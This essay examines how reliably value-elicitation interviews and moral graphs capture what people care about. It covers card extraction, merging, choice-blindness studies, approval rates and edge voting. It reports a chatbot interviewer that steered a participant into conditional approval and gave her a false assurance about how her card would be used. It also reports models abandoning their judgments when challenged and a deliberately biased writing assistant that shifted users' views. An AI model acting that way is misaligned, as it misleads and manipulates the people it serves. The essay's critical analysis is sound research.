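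The models also sorted morals that language models had written, and found no value in only 2.6% and 0.1% of them. Machine-written text evidently fits value categories more neatly than people's words do, and interview transcripts contain both. In the abortion conversation, the chatbot kept summarising what the participant seemed to value, and the extraction could have drawn on those summaries instead of her answers. To test this, a team can delete only the summaries and run the extraction again. If many cards change, the interviewer's wording has been influencing them.

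*Value Faces* (2026) describes a broader comparison. The researchers needed a model small enough to run locally because their system reads private chats. They had 12 models score the values in the researchers' own chat logs, and treated similarity to the three strongest models as a sign of quality. This is a sensible way to screen out poor models, but strong models can share a bias, just as the three chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested all shifted people's values in nearly the same direction.

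The instructions given to a model also affect how well its labels agree with a person's. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six models labelled 198 transcripts of chatbots responding to pressure from users. Their kappas against the author's labels were 0.68 to 0.81 with an early set of rules and 0.84 to 0.91 with a later codebook. Because the comparison is with one person's labels, some of the gain may come from the models more closely matching how that person reads transcripts.

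The instructions for writing values cards don't say what to do when a participant raises several concerns. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites work in which Dunivin replaced the conventions human coders pick up in training with explicit criteria, and asked the model to explain its reasoning before choosing a label. A card-writing prompt could likewise tell the model to choose the concern the participant returned to most often. This should make the cards more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate, since people return most often to whatever the chatbot keeps asking about.

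### Comparing the cards with human readings

People also need to read some of the transcripts without seeing the model's card. Each of these transcripts should have at least two readers, because people often disagree about values. For *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six experts read 12 interviews with people from China and named the most prominent Schwartz values in each. Their agreement was only 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

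People often disagree about the main value expressed in even a short text. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people chose the main value in each of 1,000 Russian texts from a list of ten, and they agreed on 62.4% of the texts (a kappa of 0.58). Individual people agreed more often, 78.1% of the time, with the label that two models had already chosen for each text. When the two people agreed, their choice almost always matched the models' label (611 of 624 texts). But the models had also helped to construct the dataset, so its texts are probably easier to classify than a real interview.

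Given these results, a model whose card matches a human reader's choice 60% of the time may be doing as well as a second human reader would. The team can only tell if it also reports how often the human readers agree, a figure the humanitarian benchmark found missing from several published evaluations.

When people disagree this much, agreement with one of them is a poor test of the model. *Agreement Is Not Quality* describes an alternative: experts check human and model coding without knowing which is which. A value project could show judges a transcript with two cards, one by the model and one by a trained person, in random order. For each card, the judges would decide whether the participant's words support every item and whether the card leaves out something more important. They would probably question "loyalty and blessing" on the "Religious Adherence" card.

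It also helps to have both the model and the person mark the remarks behind each card. The marks show whether two cards reflect a different selection of remarks or may differ only in how they word the same ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on analysing clinical transcripts with language models, similarly recommends comparing supporting excerpts to match machine-made themes with human ones.

### Values inferred from weeks of chat

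*AI and My Values* compared the values a model inferred from people's conversations with their answers to a questionnaire. The 20 participants, all in their twenties, came from the researchers' personal and professional networks. Each exchanged messages with "Day", a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4 and designed to talk like a friend. Its basic instructions did not mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages over about three and a half weeks and chatted for 3.3 hours in total, which is far longer than a value interview.

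Participants also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which has three items for each of 19 values. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each person's chats and answered the same items as if it were that person, giving a score from 1 to 6 and the evidence for it.

The model's score matched the participant's 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. Two dice would match 17% of the time and land within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not well enough to replace participants' own answers. It tended to overestimate how much participants valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

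High internal consistency in the model's scores did not guarantee agreement with the participants' own scores. For "face", which covers avoiding humiliation and protecting one's public image, both sets of scores had an internal consistency of 0.78, but the two were within one point of each other only 50.8% of the time. The model seems to have treated private embarrassment as concern for reputation. One participant said in the chats that she was embarrassed to exist, and the model gave her a 6 for wanting never to be shamed. She gave herself a 3 and explained that she doesn't much care what others think of her.

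The evidence behind some scores was weak. The model judged that one participant cared little about wealth partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch. Another had rated national security 5 out of 6 but never talked about it, and the model took his silence as a lack of interest. After reading the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own rating. Anyone comparing a model with people's self-reports should therefore collect the self-reports first, as this study did.

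Participants also compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from the model, and 15 of the 20 (75%) chose the one based on the questionnaire. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 89%. Some may have recognised their own answers. The questionnaire was not always right either. One participant who preferred the model's chart realised she had misread some questions, and another said she tended to pick answers in the middle of the scale.

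A team would have to score the same chats again to find out how repeatable the model's scores are. It could also score the first and second halves of each person's chats separately. If repeated runs on the same half agree closely but the two halves differ, the result depends more on what people happened to talk about than on chance in the scoring.

### How merging can make values look stable

After the extraction, Moral Graph Elicitation replaces a draft card with one from the shared pool if the two seem to express the same value, and otherwise adds the draft to the pool. The software searches for similar cards by their lists of things to attend to, ignoring the titles. In a talk on *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, one of the designers said the list is the important part of a card, and the generated title and description matter little.

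In the trial, about 485 people shared 85 cards, or nearly six people per card. This sharing can make people's values look more stable than they are. Suppose a parent's first draft is about taking pride in finished work and the second is about keeping to agreed rules. If the software merges both into "Inspiring Discipline", the parent appears to have given the same answer twice.

To measure the effect, a team needs to compare each person's two cards before and after merging. Here are invented results for 100 people, with blind judges comparing the drafts:

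| | Same card after merging | Different cards after merging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts express the same value | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Drafts express different values | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Merging raised the agreement rate from 55% to 70%. It hid a real difference for 20 people and created a false difference for five, perhaps because a closer match was added to the pool between their interviews.

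The team should make the same comparison for pairs of strangers. If 10% of strangers' drafts match but 40% of their merged cards do, kappa is the same before and after merging:

before: (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.50

after: (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

In this case, people's cards match more often only because there are fewer cards. Merging is still useful when two drafts differ only in wording, because it removes a difference that the extraction introduced by accident. The judges in this example already counted such drafts as the same value.

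The order in which people take part can also affect the result. Suppose a draft about pride in finished work resembles both a draft about keeping rules and a draft about following one's interests, but the last two do not resemble each other. If the draft about pride enters the pool first, all three may become one card. If the draft about rules enters first and the one about interests second, the pool will contain at least two cards.

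A team can test this by shuffling the stored drafts and running the merging again, perhaps 20 times. *Position* recommends the adjusted Rand index for comparing how different runs group the same material. The index measures how often two runs agree on whether a pair of drafts belongs together, corrected for chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

The Meaning Alignment Institute has published code and a data export for the trial, and suggests that an outside group could audit the step from chat to value. An auditor would need the original drafts as well as the final cards. The auditor would also have to find out whether participants edited their drafts or only the merged cards, which Klingefjord and colleagues leave unclear. If participants edited only the merged cards, comparing those cards with the drafts would not separate the effects of merging from those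 of editing.

Klingefjord and colleagues believe they can raise participants' approval of their merged cards from 95% to 99%, for example by using the approval data to adjust the embeddings. Without a check on the drafts, this could make the merging worse. People whose drafts expressed quite different values can all approve of a broad, agreeable card, so software tuned for approval might merge more drafts into such cards. Approval and apparent stability would then rise, while the cards recorded less about each person.

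## What participants' edits and approval show

Only the participant knows what they meant, so asking them to correct the draft card seems the obvious way to fix extraction mistakes. A parent who talked mostly about trust but received a card about discipline can point out the error, and has better grounds for doing so than any judge who reads the transcript. If participants reliably correct such errors, the finished card will be more accurate than the draft.

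But the parent is editing a fluent draft that arrives at the end of a long chat, and accepting it takes less effort than replacing it. If this anchors people to the draft, their edits will mostly tidy the wording, and their approval will be poor evidence that the card is right.

If people correct the chatbot's draft, they should reject cards that don't fit them and end with much the same card whichever of two drafts they see. If they anchor on the draft, they should accept many cards that don't fit and end with a card close to the draft. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction on values cards, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

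One such task is correcting a transcript, which researchers often send to people after a long interview. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) found that this practice added little to the accuracy of the transcripts. This is only weak evidence against editing cards, because a card interprets a person's words and so leaves more to correct than a transcript, which only records them.

### An objection that left the card unchanged

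*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* includes a full conversation in which a participant responds to her draft card, "Religious Adherence". Under the card, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs, whatever these are. She answered "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own.

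The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". It asked whether she was satisfied with the card. She said no, and repeated that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot then asked whether the card would be right if they considered only ChatGPT's conversations with her. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she wrote. The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript ends without a revised card.

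She had asked for a narrower card, which would have taken only a few extra words, but the chatbot instead narrowed the question until she could say yes. Her final yes was still conditional, and it relied on a false assurance from the chatbot about how the card would be used. A moral graph is meant to guide a model's replies to users in general, and Klingefjord and colleagues report that her value ended up in the part of the shared graph that deals with religion. Other participants voted a card called "Faith-anchored personal growth" the wisest there.

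The organisers should have recorded her objection rather than plain approval, and then decided openly what to do about it. They could still defend leaving the card unchanged. They may not want a public chatbot that supports only one faith. Their method also stores the context in which a value applies separately from the card, so "when the user is a Christian" might belong there.

One conversation can't show how often this happens. Klingefjord and colleagues printed this one because a model had rated the participant's first message, which called abortion murder, the most ideological answer in the abortion scenario, so she was probably more likely than most people to object. A current model might also handle the objection better than GPT-4 did. Any team with stored transcripts can find out how often it happens by reading every reply to a draft card and counting how many objections led to a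 change.

### What the approval figures leave open

Across the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. One of the survey questions behind such figures asked whether the values they had "submitted and voted for" expressed what they cared about, so it covered the voting as well as the card. An answer of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale counted as agreement, and someone whose approval was conditional, like the Christian participant's, could easily have given a 4.

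Answers to this question did not depend on how ideological a person's first message was. Klingefjord and colleagues had thought that strongly ideological people might find the process dishonest, and they take the result as a sign that the process identified what these people cared about. They may be right, but the same result would appear if nearly everyone approved of nearly any considerately worded card.

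The designers also asked people whose own value had lost to a "wiser" one whether they endorsed the winner over their own, and 89% did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a card expresses precisely what a person cares about, unless many of them learned something in the few minutes between the two questions, as the designers believe. The other explanation is that people readily agree with well-written cards, including one that replaces their own.

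Participants picked cards from the other two scenarios as often as cards from their own, which raises the same doubt. They weren't accepting everything, since they passed over more than 60% of the cards. But they were picking from a list, where they could compare cards, while a participant who approves a draft sees only one.

People often accept general descriptions as personal ones. In an experiment published in 1949, Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch and said it came from a test they had taken. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. A values card is similar in that it is also a short description of the reader from a source that seems to have studied them. But Forer chose sentences vague enough to suit anyone, while many people would reject a card such as "Religious Adherence". The effect should therefore be weaker for narrow cards than for broad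 ones such as "Informed Autonomy".

An approval rate of 89% or 95% would be much more informative alongside the share of people who approve a card that is wrong for them. Experiments on choice blindness have measured similar rates for other kinds of statements.

### How often people notice a wrong answer

In a choice blindness experiment, researchers secretly change a person's recorded choice and check whether the person notices. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg did this with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments should be forbidden from using large-scale e-mail monitoring to fight crime and terrorism. The original statements were on a slip of paper, which then stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off, revealing statements with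 the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed the same, so a person who had opposed surveillance now appeared to support it.

Participants read some of their answers aloud and explained them, including two that had been reversed. They noticed slightly less than half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were somewhat better at noticing reversals of strong opinions, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general did no better than others.

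Detection was lower still in two political studies. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), participants answered questions on the main issues of a Swedish election and noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers. In *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020), the researchers also gave people a false summary of themselves. People in New York in 2016 compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as "diplomatic", by marking a line between the two candidates. For 69 of these people, the researchers secretly moved many of the marks towards the middle. Those 69 corrected only 12% of the changed marks they discussed.

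The researchers then added up the marks and told almost everyone in this group that most of their answers were "open-minded", although only a quarter had given mostly neutral answers. When asked why this might be, 94% justified the score, compared with 90% of a control group that received true scores. Of the choice blindness experiments described here, this one is the most similar to approving a values card, because people responded to a short summary built from their own answers. However, being called open-minded is flattering, as most values cards are, and people might have resisted an unflattering summary more.

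*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to the data developers use to train AI systems. Fifty people recruited on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and chose the better one in each pair. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

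The reasons people gave are more informative than the headline figure:

| What the written reason drew on | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The person said that this was not their choice | 18 |
| The response they had really chosen | 69 |
| The response they had rejected | 42 |
| Neither; general praise such as "Good response" | 71 |

In about a third of cases, people described the response they had originally chosen while the other one was on the screen, so they had kept some memory of their choice even though they didn't object. They clearly built a reason from the wrong text in only about a fifth of cases. Language models did most of this classification, with some checking by hand, so the exact shares are uncertain.

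### Not noticing, or not saying

Some people who seem blind to a swap may notice it but not say so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured the pupils of people choosing between photographs or faces, because pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened when a swapped picture appeared, whether or not the person reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice and keep quiet, perhaps because they assume they pressed the wrong key or don't want to accuse the experimenter. Results also differed depending on whether the swapped pictures were similar or clearly different, so the study's design affects how blind people appear.

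This challenges the claim that people don't know their own choices, but it may apply less to moral views. In the clipboard study, Hall and colleagues questioned people more and more directly afterwards and counted anyone who claimed a suspicion as having noticed. Those who had noticed nothing seemed surprised by the explanation. Still, people also show signs of partial awareness when their political opinions are altered. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, found that people were less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they didn't detect the change.

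The card is wrong under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If people don't notice errors, the software has to make them easier to see, for instance by showing the participant's remarks beside each line of the card. If people notice but stay silent, it has to make objecting easier. The interview in Moral Graph Elicitation partly does this by asking directly whether the card is accurate, which choice blindness experiments avoid. The Christian participant did object, twice, but her case shows that an objection helps only if someone acts on it.

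The detection rates in these experiments may not carry over directly to cards. People in all the experiments had good reason to believe that the altered answer was theirs, because they remembered filling in the form or clicking the button. A participant knows that a chatbot wrote the card and expects to check it, so wrong cards should meet more objections than wrong answers do. But wrong cards may also be harder to spot, because the participant has no earlier card to remember. A parent who has rambled about homework for ten minutes has only a general impression to compare with four polished lines, whereas someone who marked "disagree" a minute ago can compare that with "agree". A wrong draft also contains some of the parent's own words, which makes it look familiar.

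People are probably not much more alert when a statement is about themselves. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no such effect in young people. Wu's 9% is likely too low for values cards, since few people care much which of two unfamiliar chatbot answers is better. The moral opinions in the clipboard study are a closer match, so a reasonable first guess is that participants would catch about half of the cards that state the opposite of their view. A card that only stresses the wrong one of several sincere concerns would be harder to catch.

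### When accepting a text changes the person

A card that misstates a participant's values can become more accurate if the participant adopts what it says. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people at a Swedish university to rate 12 policy proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers across the middle of the scale. One group only had to confirm each answer's position on the scale, while the other also had to explain the answer. Both groups could change their answers, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

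The researchers asked for the same ratings again later in the session and about a week afterwards. Attitudes had shifted towards the false answers in both groups, and the shift was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, but people more involved in politics did not correct more.

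A value interviewer that presents a draft and asks the participant to explain why it fits may therefore cause the participant to agree with it. Asking what is missing or wrong would be safer. The experiment in *Self-delivered misinformation* supports the same conclusion. When participants later filled in a questionnaire about their earlier answers, 68% of the altered answers they had accepted had moved in the altered direction, while 19% of the unaltered answers had changed.

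The influence seems mostly limited to the statement itself. The New York participants who accepted an "open-minded" score then rated the two candidates' competence much as the control group did. The Argentine study found no change in voting intentions, although the Swedish election study had found one. So a participant who accepts a poor card may come to believe it without changing what they care about more generally, in which case the card would still misrepresent their values.

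Experiments on writing with AI assistance come closer to the drafting step. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. These people's posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to an attitude survey afterwards. As with a card, the machine-written text was a suggestion that people could ignore. But the assistant was deliberately biased, and other people's arguments may carry more weight on a public issue than on one's own values. A value interviewer with no deliberate slant should have a smaller effect, though even neutral chats briefly shifted people's values in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

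Long-running surveys have a milder version of the problem. Interviewers sometimes read out a person's earlier answer ("Last time you were working as a nurse. Is that still the case?") because otherwise people describe the same job differently each year and seem to have changed jobs. The reminder removes many of these false changes, but it also makes people more likely to confirm an outdated answer. Researchers can check some answers about jobs against employment records, but no record exists of what a parent cares about. If two cards agree after a reminder, nobody can tell whether the reminder removed an error or hid a change.

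### Choosing between one's own score and the machine's

People may also side with a machine's account of them because it has persuaded them, rightly or wrongly. In *ConvScale*, Qin, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people in Singapore to complete a ten-item questionnaire on self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to deal with problems. The same people also did an AI interview covering the ten items, and half of them did the interview first. A language model then picked out the relevant remarks from the interview and scored each item, with a written explanation.

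The interview scores were less internally consistent than the questionnaire answers (Cronbach's alpha of 0.60 versus 0.85), but with so few people, the margins of error overlap (0.22 to 0.82 and 0.70 to 0.93). Part of the gap may also come from people ticking similar boxes throughout a questionnaire, which raises alpha without making the answers more accurate. People's overall scores from the two methods correlated at 0.58.

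Participants then reviewed the items on which the two scores differed and chose a final score for each. Of 72 disagreements, they settled 38 in favour of the AI's score and 31 in favour of their own, and chose a new score for the other three. Those who chose the AI's score said that it had identified things they had overlooked, that they had underrated themselves, or that their own examples contradicted their answers. Some said the AI had helped them understand what the points on the scale meant.

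People who kept their own scores mostly objected that the interview gave the AI too little evidence. One wrote that the AI had relied on a single example of failing to stick to goals, although there were many more. Others had been thinking of life outside work, or felt that coping well once did not make them confident in general. A few disagreed with the standard, for example about whether asking for help is a strength. The complaint about single examples also applies to a values card, which may be based on one story.

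These results fit both accounts of editing, since the AI may have corrected careless answers or people may have deferred to it. The comparison was also uneven, because the AI's score came with highlighted evidence and an argument, while the person's own score was only a number. When participants in *AI and My Values* compared charts without knowing their source, most preferred the one based on their own answers. The tasks differ too much to compare the results directly, but a team can run a fair comparison by hiding the source of each text and giving reasons for both or for neither.

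Findings about self-efficacy also apply only partly to values, because behaviour is weaker evidence of what someone values. If someone says they can't solve problems and then describes solving three, the examples are good evidence against the rating. But people can care about something they have failed to live up to. The Christian participant said that when she thought she was pregnant in college, she would have had an abortion. A model that inferred her values from that story alone would have concluded the opposite of her present view.

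### What wrong labels do to a trained model

An experiment by Wu with reward models is relevant to whether a few wrongly approved cards would affect the final AI system. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to give higher scores to the kind of response people prefer, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot. Wu randomly reversed some of the choices in a public collection of 160,800 and trained reward models on the result.

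| Choices reversed | Fall in accuracy on new pairs | Pairs on which the model changed its preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

When a tenth of the choices were wrong, the smaller of two models changed which response it preferred on about one pair in nine. Accuracy, the usual check, hardly moved because some of these changes corrected earlier mistakes. The average gap between the model's scores for the better and the worse response halved when about 16% of the choices were wrong, compared with about 33% for a larger model.

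Wrong choices also had a larger effect when the two options had close scores. The smaller model changed its preference on 40% of new pairs when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the clearest difference. People are probably most likely to accept a wrong card in these close cases, where two concerns matter about equally.

The 91% figure is the share of deliberate swaps that people let pass. Ordinary annotation software doesn't swap anyone's choices, so the figure doesn't measure how much training data is wrong. No one has measured how wrong cards affect a model trained from a moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that developers could turn the graph's "wiser than" links into pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and mistakes in the cards would then reach the reward model. Those mistakes might do more harm than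 Wu's random reversals, because a chatbot that misreads people tends to misread them all in the same direction.

### Recording and classifying the edits

To judge whether edits correct the machine's errors, the organisers have to keep the draft from before any merging, the card the participant saw, each requested change, the chatbot's reply, the final card and the time spent on each. They should also store the participant's approval word for word. A database with only the "Religious Adherence" card and a "yes" would omit most of what was informative in that exchange.

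Two people, working separately, can then sort the edits into three kinds.

| Kind of edit | Example for the "Inspiring Discipline" card | What it means for the stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Encourage discipline" instead of "instil" it | The value is the same |
| Scope | Only for children old enough to plan their own time | The value is the same, but applies in fewer situations |
| Reversal | Discipline isn't the point; he should enjoy learning | The draft recorded the wrong value |

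Scope and reversal can be hard to tell apart, so the sorters need a rule. They can count an edit as a reversal if someone following the edited card would attend to different things in the original scenario, and as a change of scope if the difference appears only in other scenarios. By this rule, the Christian participant's objection concerned scope, because the girl in the message is a Christian and the card gives the same guidance about her either way.

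Objections that never became edits need the same treatment, along with a note of what the chatbot did next. The report should then give separate figures for people who approved the first draft outright, people who approved after a change, and people who approved only on a condition or after the chatbot had argued with them. The chatbot's instructions should forbid it from arguing with participants. After an objection, the chatbot should show a revised card or save the objection as unresolved. Anything it says about how the organisers will use the cards should come from a fixed text that they have checked.

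A language model doing the final check instead would have a different weakness, because models often change their judgments when challenged. When Wu told 13 models that the response they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider, a typical model switched its choice about 91% of the time. A model that checks cards against transcripts should therefore not see whether the participant or the interviewer liked the card.

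### Testing whether approval means anything

The log records the mistakes that participants corrected, but not the ones they missed. To estimate how many they missed, researchers can show a random group of participants a decoy (another person's card for the same scenario) in place of their own draft and ask the usual question about whether it is accurate.

Suppose that 95% of participants approve their own draft and 80% approve a decoy. If the 80% would have approved any decent card, only the other 20% were really checking, and the share of those who accepted their own card is

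(0.95 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.75

A 95% approval rate then amounts to 75% among the people whose approval is informative. Because people hold more than one value, some decoys will happen to fit, so judges should first remove those that match the participant's own draft.

The decoys also help to estimate how many drafts were wrong. If participants reverse 6% of genuine drafts, and reject 60% of decoys, then roughly

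0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 0.10

or 10% of the drafts recorded the wrong value. If people caught only 9% of wrong cards, as with the swapped choices in Wu's experiment, the same 6% would imply that two thirds of the drafts were wrong. The number of edits therefore means little without a detection rate. The estimate assumes that a genuine mistake is as easy to spot as a decoy. Genuine mistakes are probably harder to spot, because they contain the participant's own words, so the true error rate is likely to be higher.

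Decoys involve some deception, which the organisers can reduce by telling everyone at the start that some cards may be deliberately wrong. The warning will also make people read more carefully, so it is worth keeping in the real process. Because false answers caused lasting changes in Sweden, the software should reveal each decoy as soon as the participant responds to it and never ask anyone to justify a decoy.

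Researchers can test whether participants anchor on the draft card without deceiving anyone. Repeated extraction often produces two different cards from the same transcript, and the software can randomly choose which one the participant sees. Suppose the transcripts of 100 parents each yielded one draft about discipline and one about curiosity, and 50 parents see each version. If the parents' final cards match the topic of the draft they saw, the draft determined the result. If about 70% of the final cards in both groups are about discipline, the participants corrected the drafts.

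Another random group can summarise what matters to them in the scenario, in two or three sentences, after the conversation but before seeing a draft. This tests the effect of the draft, whereas asking for the summary before the conversation tests the effect of the chat. If people who wrote first make scope changes or reversals to 30% of their drafts, compared with 12% among people who did not write first, then many in the second group probably accepted drafts they would otherwise have changed. Writing first may also make people stubborn about their own phrasing, so the sorters should leave wording edits out of this comparison.

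Immediate approval is the weakest test, and a later one can supplement it. About a week after the interview, the software can show participants the original draft, the final card and anything they wrote themselves, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which they stand by and how sure they are. Certainty is worth asking about because confidence dropped in the Argentine study even when people hadn't noticed an altered answer. If people who made a reversal still prefer their edited card, the edit was probably a real correction. If they choose about equally between the draft and the final card, the edit made little difference to how well the card fits them.

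A preference for an unedited draft is harder to interpret, because people may have adopted the draft's value as their own in the meantime, as the Swedish participants adopted false answers for at least a week. The texts participants wrote before the draft appeared help show whether this happened. If a participant's text expressed the same value as the draft, their preference confirms that value. If it expressed a different one, the participant changed during the process, and the organisers can't treat the card as a record of what that person cared about when they arrived.

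## Whether the group result would come out the same again

A value project combines its participants' cards into a group result, which can stay the same even when many individuals change their minds. A small example comes from citizens' juries, in which a group of people chosen to resemble the public hears witnesses for several days, discusses a policy and votes. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, asked 17 jurors before and after the hearings whether local authorities planning care homes should have access to patient records. The number who said yes was six both times, but six jurors had changed their answer, three in each direction.

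### When individual changes cancel out

Changes in individual answers cancel exactly only by luck, but in large groups they mostly cancel as long as one person's error is unrelated to anyone else's. If half the population cares most about discipline, the share in a random sample of 500 people will usually be within about four points of 50%, and in a sample of 2,000, within about two.

Random errors do still distort the totals. Suppose 65% of people think one value is wiser than another, and everyone has a 15% chance of giving the opposite of their real view. (This is within the 6 to 20% range that Keswani and colleagues found for repeated moral choices.) The expected share of "yes" votes is then

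0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.605

The majority loses more votes to mistakes than it gains from them because it has more people who can make them. Its lead shrinks but does not reverse, so the majority will still win a large enough vote.

That does not hold for errors everyone shares, such as a slant in the chatbot or in a story.

### How votes become a moral graph

In Moral Graph Elicitation, an "edge" is a link marking one card as wiser than another in a context, such as "when motivation is an issue". A language model writes the context labels. In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 also chose which pairs of cards people voted on, by grouping cards that could be more or less wise versions of each other.

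For each pair of values, it worked out what both were really about, what the second clarified about the first, and how the items on the first card would change. It then turned this into a story. In the story about "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", the narrator sticks to routines and ends up exhausted, then chats with a friend about astronomy and happily spends hours reading about it. Each participant voted on three such stories.

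According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, an edge forms if a majority agrees. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report on the same trial describes a stricter rule. It lists four possible answers (wiser, less wise, an unrelated concern, or unsure), while the later paper lists three (yes, no or not sure). An edge then has to pass two tests. It fails the first if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way. It fails the second if the answers are too spread out, which the institute measures by their entropy:

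entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of people giving each answer. With four answers, entropy runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 2, when all four are equally common. These three invented votes have the same majority:

| Wiser | Less wise | Unrelated | Unsure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.93 |
| 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 13 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.48 |

All three pass a simple majority rule. Under the stricter rule, the second would probably fail on direction and the third could fail on entropy. So even if the same 13 people support an edge again in a second run, it can disappear because the other seven answered differently.

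PageRank, a method designed for ranking web pages, then picks the winning cards in each context. A card scores highly if other high-scoring cards point to it. In the usual version, every card starts with the same base score and passes on 85% of its total score, divided among the cards it points to.

Suppose "keeping rules" points to discipline, discipline points to curiosity, and "obedience" points to family trust. With a base score of 1, discipline and family trust each get 1.85, and curiosity ranks first with 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57. If the edge from discipline to curiosity fails by one vote, curiosity's score drops to 1, and it falls from first place to a tie for last.

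Klingefjord and colleagues chose PageRank because it lets votes build on one another. This assumes that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A, and they say this assumption needs more research. The ranking method also affected their results. In the abortion scenario, "Informed Autonomy" rose in the PageRank ranking as they included votes from more participants, but fell slightly when they ranked cards by direct votes.

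### How easily chance can remove an edge

Five hundred participants who each read three stories produce about 1,500 votes. The 2023 report counted 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider, so those edges averaged at most about 21 votes each.

Suppose 20 people vote on an edge that 65% of the population would support. A strict majority requires 11 votes, so the edge fails if it gets 10 or fewer:

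Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.65^*k* × 0.35^(20 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 10, ≈ 0.122

The edge therefore fails about 12% of the time because of who happens to vote. If 15% of answers also flip at random, 0.65 in the sum becomes 0.605 and the failure rate rises to 23.0%. Two separate runs would then agree on whether the edge exists about 65% of the time, compared with 79% without the flips.

Edges with strong support are much safer. At 85% true support, the failure rate is below 0.1% without flips and about 1.6% with them.

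Adding voters reduces the damage from random flips but makes a shared error worse. Suppose only 45% of people really think the second value is wiser, but an appealing story persuades one in five of the others to vote yes. The share of "yes" votes is then 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.56. The table shows how often an edge would form under a strict majority rule.

| Situation | 20 voters | 100 voters | 500 voters |
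|---|---|---|---|
| 65% true support, no errors | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 65% true support, 15% random flips | 77% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 45% true support, no errors | 25% | 13% | 1% |
| 45% true support, persuasive story | 63% | 87% | Over 99% |

With 500 voters, the persuasive story creates a false edge almost every time. Every repetition with the same story would confirm it.

### Why one account has 71 edges and the other 100

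The 2023 report says disagreement about direction eliminated two of the 71 potential edges, which leaves at most 69. The 2024 paper, which appears to describe the same trial, reports 100 edges among 85 cards. It also says the designers left out a recommendation about 4% of the time because they could not resolve a conflict.

Neither document explains the difference. The most likely reason is that the paper used a looser rule, since a plain majority accepts some edges that the direction and entropy tests reject. The paper may also have required fewer votes per edge. Or the two documents may count edges differently, because the same pair of cards can have one edge in each of several contexts. Applying both rules to the stored votes would show which explanation is right. If the rule accounts for most of the gap, the choice of rule changed the group result more than the disagreement among participants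 did.

Even with 100 edges, the graph connects less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs among its 85 cards. Each card has between two and three edges on average, so losing one can easily change its rank.

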